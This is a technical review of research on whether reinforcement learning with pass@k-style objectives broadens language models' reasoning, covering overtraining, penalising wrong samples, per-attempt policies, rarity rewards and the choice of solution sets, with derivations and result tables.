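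Chen and colleagues consider a problem that the model solves once in eight samples. If the success rate really is 1/8, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. By that estimate, pass@256 has almost no room to improve on any problem with at least one success. Further training on such a problem can only make the model solve it more reliably, while concentrating probability on the responses it samples most often. They call this overtraining.

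One success in eight samples is weak evidence that a problem's true success rate p is near 1/8. A problem with p = 0.01 yields at least one success in eight samples about 8% of the time. Its pass@256 is only 0.92 and its pass@256 prompt weight is about 20, so reinforcing that success is quite useful. Calculating the weight from the observed rate of 1/8 would instead give 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Still, most updates in their run went to problems the model solved often. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. The share of problems solved in at least seven of eight samples rose from 16% to 64%. The table gives average scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench, two tests the model had not trained on.

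| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Nearly all of the gain in pass@1 came in the first five epochs. The last 15 epochs raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points.

Pass@256 depends only on p, the success rate on each problem, so p must have fallen on some problems. These were test problems, so training on other problems must have lowered p by changing parameters that the model uses for both. Any explanation of the drop must therefore include interference between prompts.

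### Problems gained and lost

Chen and colleagues tracked 976 problems from Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, drawing 256 samples per problem at each stage. Before training, the model failed every try on 265 of them. It solved 70 of these at least once after two epochs, and 38 after 20 epochs. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems it had solved before training.

Some of these changes are luck. If an unchanged model produces one correct answer across two batches of 256 answers, that answer is equally likely to fall in either batch. Two correct answers both fall in the second batch 25% of the time, and five all fall there 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 21 had only one correct answer, and three had five or more. The 3% figure is for a single problem chosen in advance, so a few such cases among hundreds of problems are unsurprising. But one problem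 had at least ten correct answers, which luck would produce less than once in a thousand cases.

The losses are much more certain than the gains. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, but there were four times as many losses as gains. Before training, the model had given at least five correct answers to 32 of the 152 lost problems.

Chen and colleagues also count 134 of the 265 unsolved problems as solved by at least one of six checkpoints. But the six checkpoints together had 1,536 more tries per problem, and even an unchanged model would solve some of the problems with that many tries, so the count is weak evidence of new abilities. The experiment does show that pass@256 can fall even as the model makes real gains on a few problems, though those gains may come from making very rare solutions more common.

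### What a group of failures can teach

If problems where at least one of eight samples succeeds leave no room for improvement, a natural experiment is to train only on problems where all eight fail. GRPO can't learn from these problems because every advantage in such a group is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls them "inert training data".

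Chen and colleagues instead gave each correct sample +1 and each wrong one −1, without subtracting the group's mean. Their plain version, REINFORCE, subtracts a running average of past rewards, but a failure stays below that average as long as the model succeeds on other problems. If all eight responses to a problem fail, each gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

Penalising wrong responses can teach the model something because probabilities add up to 1, so any probability those responses lose goes to others. Let π be the probability the model gives a response, and p the total probability of correct responses. The gradient of log π is zero on average over everything the model might write. Correct responses contribute ∇p to that average, so wrong ones contribute −∇p. Penalising wrong responses therefore moves the model in the same average direction as rewarding correct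 ones.

Now suppose training updates the model only when all n samples fail. This happens with probability (1 − p)^n, and the average push from a failed sample is ∇p/(1 − p). The expected update, averaged over the n samples, is

(1 − p)^(n−1) · ∇p,

which is exactly the pass@n gradient divided by n. Training with penalties on groups of eight failures is therefore pass@8 training in another form, apart from clipping and similar details. The set gets −1 if every sample fails and 0 otherwise, instead of 0 and 1.

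This result is one of the few in the dispute that bear directly on pass@k training. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, its pass@256 ended higher than the base model's on two hard tests. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the decline was larger when successes were more frequent.

Yu's claim that a group of failures gives no signal is thus true of GRPO but not of every method, though the signal is very weak where it exists. At p = 0.005, one failure pushes the model towards correct answers, on average, about 0.5% as strongly as one success does, and the rest of the update is noise. If p were exactly 0, the pushes would cancel out.

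The rise in pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before either. If the model has a 90% chance of solving a problem within 256 tries, it will still fail eight times in a row 93% of the time. So the groups without a success must have included many problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

### Penalising mistakes and preserving variety

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of relying on penalties. Its method, W-RF, gives correct samples less weight than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reward for correct samples by 0.3 and kept the full penalty for wrong samples.

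On one prompt, rewarding successes and penalising mistakes both push the model along ∇p in expectation, but their effects differ when there are few samples. Rewarding a sampled success makes that response more likely relative to correct solutions that weren't sampled. Penalising a sampled mistake takes probability from it and spreads that probability over everything else, including correct solutions that the model didn't sample.

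Not every penalty preserves variety, though. Suppose the next token has three candidates, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With one adjustable score per token and a step of 0.1, penalising the most likely token changes the probabilities to about 0.795, 0.154 and 0.051. Penalising the rarest changes them to about 0.815, 0.143 and 0.042. The middle token's probability also falls in the second case, because the most likely token gains more probability than the penalised token loses.

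Peng and colleagues, whose experiments Yu cites, observed this kind of concentration in *SimKO* (October 2025). They tracked the probabilities of the most likely tokens during training and found that the top token gained at the expense of the others. Larger gains correlated with worse pass@k, which led them to propose a remedy. According to *SofT-GRPO* (2025), SimKO spreads the reward for a correct sample over several of the most likely tokens at points where the model is uncertain. In wrong samples, it penalises the top token more strongly than the others. In the example, that would mean favouring the first kind of penalty over the second.

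Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, changes which problems the model learns from. It treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, updates that belief from the eight samples, and averages the pass@k prompt weight over the result:

u(m) = the average of k(1 − p)^(k−1), given m successes in n samples.

For k = 256 and one success in eight, this gives a weight of 0.27, which is far less extreme than 4 × 10⁻¹³. Training used k = 16, where the weights are 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. Problems with four or more successes drop out. The method is therefore close to pass@16 training with an estimated weight, plus the reduced reward for correct samples. The table lists pass@1 and then pass@256, as percentages.

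| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

With plain REINFORCE, pass@256 on the four tests fell to 92.0%, 68.7%, 72.4% and 50.0%. W-RF avoided part of that loss, stopping early avoided more, and gating avoided all of it while keeping most of the gain in pass@1. But gating ended within half a point of the base model's pass@256 on the first three tests, and the 10-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30, from a single run. These scores are good evidence that reweighting problems preserves rare solutions, but they show little sign of new ones.

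### Gains that better prompting could also produce

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether a base model can already solve problems that it seems to solve only after training. They took 29 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. When they drew 64 samples per problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

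This result is weaker evidence than it seems because a problem counted as unsolved if the base model got it wrong under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. With random sampling, the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, and in 78% of cases it needed no more than eight tries. This made it easy for training to amplify solutions the model already had. The experiment can't show what happens to problems that a model solves once in 10,000 tries.

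Another experiment by Du and colleagues shows that learning the answer format can look like better reasoning. During training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned a reward only if its answer was correct and enclosed in the required markers. Its accuracy by that standard rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but with the markers ignored, it rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. They got the same effect without training, by strengthening internal signals in the base model linked to layout, such as line breaks and the start of a new step. However, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy with the markers ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%, so better formatting can't account for all of the improvement.

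Worked examples in the prompt can also reveal abilities that a base model doesn't show without them. In one comparison, they raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, still well short of the trained model's 61.4%. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no examples, so their comparison may understate what those models can do. Their base models still outperformed the trained models at large k, so better prompts would probably have strengthened their conclusion.

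### Agents that search before they answer

More attempts may not make up for missing information. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film must look up the director before it can search for that person's nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore measured success while limiting both the number of attempts (k) and the number of search rounds in each attempt (T).

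Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 questions and was allowed to search ten paragraphs per question. It was then tested on 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, 100 that needed two independent searches, and 100 MATH-500 problems without a search tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching.

| Problems | Base model | After GRPO | Gained | Lost |
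|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

On questions that require searches in sequence, the trained model scored slightly lower than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but higher from about four attempts onward. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the base model overtakes the trained one as attempts increase, even though their models were also trained on single answers. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do.

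The numbers are too small to show that the trained model solves problems the base model cannot. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five gains to one loss or better would occur 11% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains to two losses, and a split that good or better would occur 2% of the time, so training probably had some effect. But the base model may already have been able to solve the five gained questions occasionally, since 64 attempts often miss a solution that has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt.

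Zhai and colleagues also describe the change as a reweighting of strategies the base model already had, towards those that more often lead to a correct answer. Both models stopped benefiting from extra searches after two rounds, so training hadn't taught the model to carry out longer chains. The base model assigned higher probability to the trained model's search queries than to its reasoning about the results. Training preserved variety, with an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 before. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions, the average was only 14.7, and the model solved 73 of the questions that needed searches in sequence.

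### What a sound test of new reasoning needs

A test of whether training creates new abilities should first measure how often the base model already solves each problem. If a model fails N times in a row, its success rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 samples per problem, far more than the 64 to 1,024 that these experiments used. Researchers should use one batch of samples to choose the problems and a fresh batch to measure the base model, because it will have failed some problems in the first batch only by chance. Sampling the base model twice would also show how many problems appear to be gained or lost by chance alone.

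Sampling whole solutions can't measure very small probabilities, but researchers could estimate them by breaking a solution into steps. Suppose the trained model's solution includes three unusual steps, and the base model takes each one 1% of the time once it has taken the ones before. The base model would then produce all three about once in a million attempts. Researchers could get a rough estimate of each step's probability by starting the base model just before that step and drawing a few hundred continuations. Multiplying the estimates gives only a lower limit on the base model's chance of solving the problem, because it may have other ways to solve it.

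The number of tries during training also matters. In Chen and colleagues' main run, the model attempted each training problem 20 times with eight samples each time, or 160 tries. If its success rate on a problem were one in a million, it would have a 0.016% chance of solving it even once in those tries. If it still learned to solve the problem, it would almost certainly have acquired the ability from other problems. Yu's one-prompt argument leaves out this kind of transfer.

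Correct answers have to be hard to reach by luck, so programs checked by thorough tests and proofs checked by software are better than short numerical answers. Where only short answers are available, people should judge samples of the reasoning without knowing which model wrote them. Each model should run with the prompt and sampling temperature that work best for it, and correctness should be scored separately from format. Sorting the correct solutions by approach would then show whether the trained model solves a problem in a way that the base model doesn't.

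To show whether rewarding sets of answers helps, the experiment would also have to compare pass@k training with pass@1 training, including a pass@1 run with smaller updates on easy problems. Researchers could then give the base model and every trained model thousands of tries, instead of the eight in ByteDance's puzzle tests, and see whether the model trained on pass@k solved any problems that the others couldn't.

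## Training a separate policy for each attempt

All the pass@k methods described so far draw every sample from one policy. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, instead trained a separate policy for each attempt and drew one sample from each. On four small reasoning tasks, five policies together solved more problems in five tries than a single policy did. The gain seems to have come mainly from different policies solving different problems, and on three of the tasks the five policies were on average less accurate than the single one.

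The Boston University group trained separate policies because independent samples from a single policy tend to repeat the same approach. Suppose a policy has five ways of solving problems and uses each 20% of the time. The chance that five samples include all five ways is only 5!/5⁵, or 3.84%, and any uneven split lowers it further. But pass@5 needs only one correct sample. If exactly one way works on a given problem, five samples include it 67% of the time. One sample from each of five policies, each specialised in a different way, would include it every time.

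### How the other policies change the gradient

If policy i solves a prompt with probability p_i, the chance that at least one of k policies solves it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_k).

The parameters of policy i affect only p_i, so the gradient for policy i is ∇p_i times the product of (1 − p_j) over every other policy j, which is the chance that all the others fail. With two policies, this weight is 0.1 on a prompt that the other policy solves with probability 0.9, and 0.95 on one it solves with probability 0.05. Each policy therefore learns most from prompts that the others fail. When one policy makes every attempt, the weight depends only on its own success rate, so training can't direct different attempts to different prompts.

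On a single prompt, each policy's gradient still points in the same direction as the gradient of its own pass@1, much as in Yu's argument for one policy. The objective also still does not depend on which correct path a policy takes. If one policy nearly always solves the fourth-degree equation by factoring, the other gets the same small weight whether it also factors or substitutes y = √(a + x).

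The earlier pair of look-alike geometry problems, one needing coordinates and the other similar triangles, shows how specialisation can start. A single policy can average at most 0.75 on pass@2, but two policies can reach 1 if one always uses coordinates and the other always uses similar triangles. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that they use coordinates. The derivative of average pass@2 is (1 − 2q₂)/2 with respect to q₁ and (1 − 2q₁)/2 with respect to q₂, so each policy moves towards the method that the other uses less. If q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the gradient lowers both, but its q₂ component is three times as large. Once q₂ drops below 0.5, q₁ rises again and the policies separate. Two identical policies would stay identical under exact gradients, but random sampling soon makes them differ.

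Mahajan and colleagues prove a related result for linear models. If the correct output follows different linear rules in different regions, several linear predictors can together cover every region exactly, but no single one can. A language model is less limited, since one policy can use different methods on different prompts as long as it can tell the prompts apart.

### Five adapters on one model

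Training five full language models would take a lot of compute, so the group froze one model and trained five LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters for it. Each adapter adds a small correction to the model's weight matrices, and its rank limits how complex the correction can be. For the arithmetic task, the group trained five small networks instead.

The leave-one-out advantage would have given the adapters few updates, so the group used a different rule. If m of the five responses are correct, one correct response, chosen at random, gets an advantage of 1 − m/5, and the others get 0. This rule no longer follows the pass@5 gradient exactly. In effect, the first success in a set gets a value of 0.8, the second 0.3, the third 0.13 and the fourth 0.05, so a policy still gets some credit for solving a problem that another policy has already solved.

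The four tasks were:

- making a valid equation from three digits, such as 2 × 3 = 6;
- working out from their statements which of two people always lie and which always tell the truth (knights and knaves);
- filling in a 4×4 Sudoku with 12 of its 16 cells empty;
- solving school word problems with new names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic).

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B for the two kinds of logic puzzle and Llama 3.1 8B for the word problems. The single-policy runs used the same advantage rule but drew all five samples from one policy. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, and pass@1 for the five policies is the average of their individual scores.

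| Task | Pass@1, one policy | Pass@1, five policies | Pass@5, one policy | Pass@5, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 99.7 |
| Knights and knaves | 56.8 | 39.8 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| Sudoku | 40.9 | 34.6 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
| Word problems | 52.1 | 56.6 | 85.5 | 90.4 |

On the word problems, two of the three single-policy runs collapsed late in training, while none of the five-policy runs did. For the two that collapsed, the table uses scores from before the collapse.

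Extra parameters don't explain the gain on Sudoku. A single adapter with five times the rank, and so as many trainable parameters as the five together, also scored 74.2%. But on knights and knaves, the larger adapter reached 92.5%, close to the five adapters' 93.2%. Five adapters trained separately with the same total computing power did worse on Sudoku than five trained together.

Using each policy exactly once also mattered. When each of the five tries used a randomly chosen policy from the group, pass@5 was lower on every task, and on three of the four it was below the single policy's score. This is because uneven success rates help only if the strongest policy for a prompt is sure to be used. If two policies solve a prompt with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, one sample from each succeeds 91% of the time, but two samples from randomly chosen policies succeed only 75% of the time.

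The size of the lead also depended on the choice of advantage. With the leave-one-out advantage, which does follow the pass@5 gradient, five adapters scored 75.9% on Sudoku and one adapter scored 73.4%, a lead of 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.3. Much of the 6-point lead in the main experiment therefore depended on the more frequent updates.

### New reasoning or a division of work

The five Sudoku adapters learned to solve different puzzles. Mahajan and colleagues tested each one by having it always choose the most likely next token. Of the puzzles that at least one adapter solved in this test, 44.0% were solved by exactly one adapter and 6.0% by all five.

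This doesn't show that any adapter found a new way to reason. All five began as copies of one adapter that had trained for 40,000 steps on easier Sudokus, and that adapter may already have been able to solve the same puzzles, but too rarely to do so reliably in five tries.

The adapters' individual scores suggest that they divided up abilities the model already had. One sample from an average Sudoku adapter was correct 34.6% of the time, but five samples from the best adapter in each run solved only 46% to 48% of the puzzles. The single policy improved much more with repeated tries, from 40.9% to 74.2%. Each adapter had concentrated on a narrow range of answers, and most of the variety was between adapters. With 25 tries, five from each adapter, the adapters might lose their lead over the single policy, because repeated samples from the same adapter add little.

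In arithmetic, the five networks came to prefer different operators. Three mostly used the remainder operator, but on largely different problems. The least accurate network solved 15.8% of problems on its own, while the five together solved 99.7%. All five had trained on correct answers for 100 steps before reinforcement learning, so they had probably seen the operators before they specialised.

Knights and knaves is a poor test of reasoning at five tries, because two people who each either lie or tell the truth allow only four possible answers. Four policies that each always gave a different answer would together solve every puzzle without reading it, with an average accuracy of 25%. The trained adapters averaged between 33% and 45%, above this but below the single policy's 57%. Some pairs of adapters solved nearly the same puzzles while others overlapped very little, as one would expect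 if each adapter favored a particular answer. Counting how often each adapter gave each answer would test this.

Sudoku is much harder to guess, since there are 288 ways to complete an empty 4×4 grid. But each puzzle has only one solution, so two correct grids can't show whether the adapters reasoned differently. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) draws a distinction that would help here, between never starting on a valid kind of solution and starting on one but making a mistake later. If the adapters all start the same way and go wrong on different puzzles, they raise pass@5 without adding a new approach.

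Policies can complement one another even without joint training. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that models trained independently converge on different answers, so combining responses from two models covered more correct solutions than either model alone.

### Rewards for rare or different solutions

Other groups have rewarded variety directly, but this doesn't always help. UpSkill, which rewards a model for giving distinguishable responses, had a lower pass@5 on the arithmetic task than even the single policy trained without such a reward.

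In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. (This is not the He who studied training on majority answers.) GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs in a group, so they reduced the reward for the more likely ones. A correct proof earns about 0.75 if it is the most likely of 32 attempts at a theorem, and almost 1 if it is the least likely. Wrong proofs always earn 0.

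Training used each of the 9,600 theorems only once, so the model attempted every theorem before training on it. With 32 tries per theorem, an unchanged copy of the model solved 7,707, the model trained with GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the rarity reward solved 8,065.

But for the best version, He and colleagues also made two passes over each batch of samples and penalised drift from the starting model more strongly. With those two changes and no rarity reward, the model solved 8,008 theorems. With the rarity reward and only one pass, it solved 8,023. The extra pass and the rarity reward therefore seem to have much the same effect.

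In a larger run, the rarity reward raised pass@128 on 200 new theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. Lucky guesses can't explain the gain, because Lean rejects incomplete proofs. However, DeepSeek's own version of the same model, trained with ordinary GRPO, reached 87.5%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on rewarding rarity. The reward also treats an unusual wording of a familiar proof as rare.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, avoided that problem by having a larger language model sort the samples for each question by approach. They then divided each sample's GRPO advantage by the number of samples that shared its approach, or by that number raised to a power below 1. Suppose three of eight attempts at the fourth-degree equation solve it by factoring, one solves it by substitution, and four try other approaches and fail. GRPO gives each correct attempt +1. With the full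 division, the substitution still gets 1 and each factoring solution gets 1/3, so the two approaches receive the same total credit. The method helps a rare approach only if at least one sample uses it.

Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k on AIME problems, averaged over values of k up to 64, was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 after training with the rarity weights. Hu and colleagues listed the human methods for 20 AIME problems and looked for them in 32 samples. The trained model used more of them than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five listed methods, up from two before training. The added methods may be new to the model, or it may have used them too rarely before training for them to appear in 32 samples.

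Models with similar pass@k scores can differ substantially in how varied their correct answers are. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. Before training, they prompted the model for approaches it hadn't yet tried and stored the correct queries. They then used GRPO while also training the model to reproduce the stored queries. The trained model's pass@128 was 74.8%, compared with 73.6% before training and 73.7% for a model trained with the objective from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Its 128 samples per question contained an average of 9.1 differently structured correct queries, compared with 6.2 for the model trained with the other objective.

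In the same experiment, pass@128 was 68% to 69% with an explicit bonus for varied responses, below the untrained model's score. d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that rewards for variety helped less consistently than training on stored solutions.

### Choosing attempts that don't fail together

Judging attempts one at a time can make a set worse even when the model doesn't change. In *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning*, Salmani, Javanmard and colleagues (2026) had eight models begin 128 solutions to each mathematics problem, then compared ways of choosing, after 4,000 tokens, which k to finish. One method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which partial solutions will succeed, and keeps those with the highest scores.

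Compared with random choice, this raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 46.9% to 49.2% but lowered its pass@16 from 82.3% to 81.2%. Five of the eight models showed the same pattern, though in three of those five, pass@16 fell by 0.6 points or less.

Partial solutions with high scores tend to be similar, so they tend to fail together. On one problem, the 16 best-scoring solutions all ended in a wrong answer, while 7 of 16 chosen at random were correct. In the extreme case, 16 solutions that always succeed or fail together, with a 60% chance of success, have a pass@16 of 60%, while 16 independent solutions with only a 15% chance each have a pass@16 of 93%.

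Salmani and colleagues instead estimated the chance that a whole set would fail, and repeatedly added the partial solution that reduced it most. For Qwen3-8B, this raised pass@4 to 68.6%, from 67.2% with random choice, and raised pass@16 to 83.0%. As in the five-policy objective, the value of one more attempt depends on how often the others fail. For each problem, every method chose from the same 128 solutions, generated by an unchanged model. The researchers excluded problems the model solved in all or none of those tries. The differences in pass@k therefore come entirely from which of the model's existing solutions each method kept.
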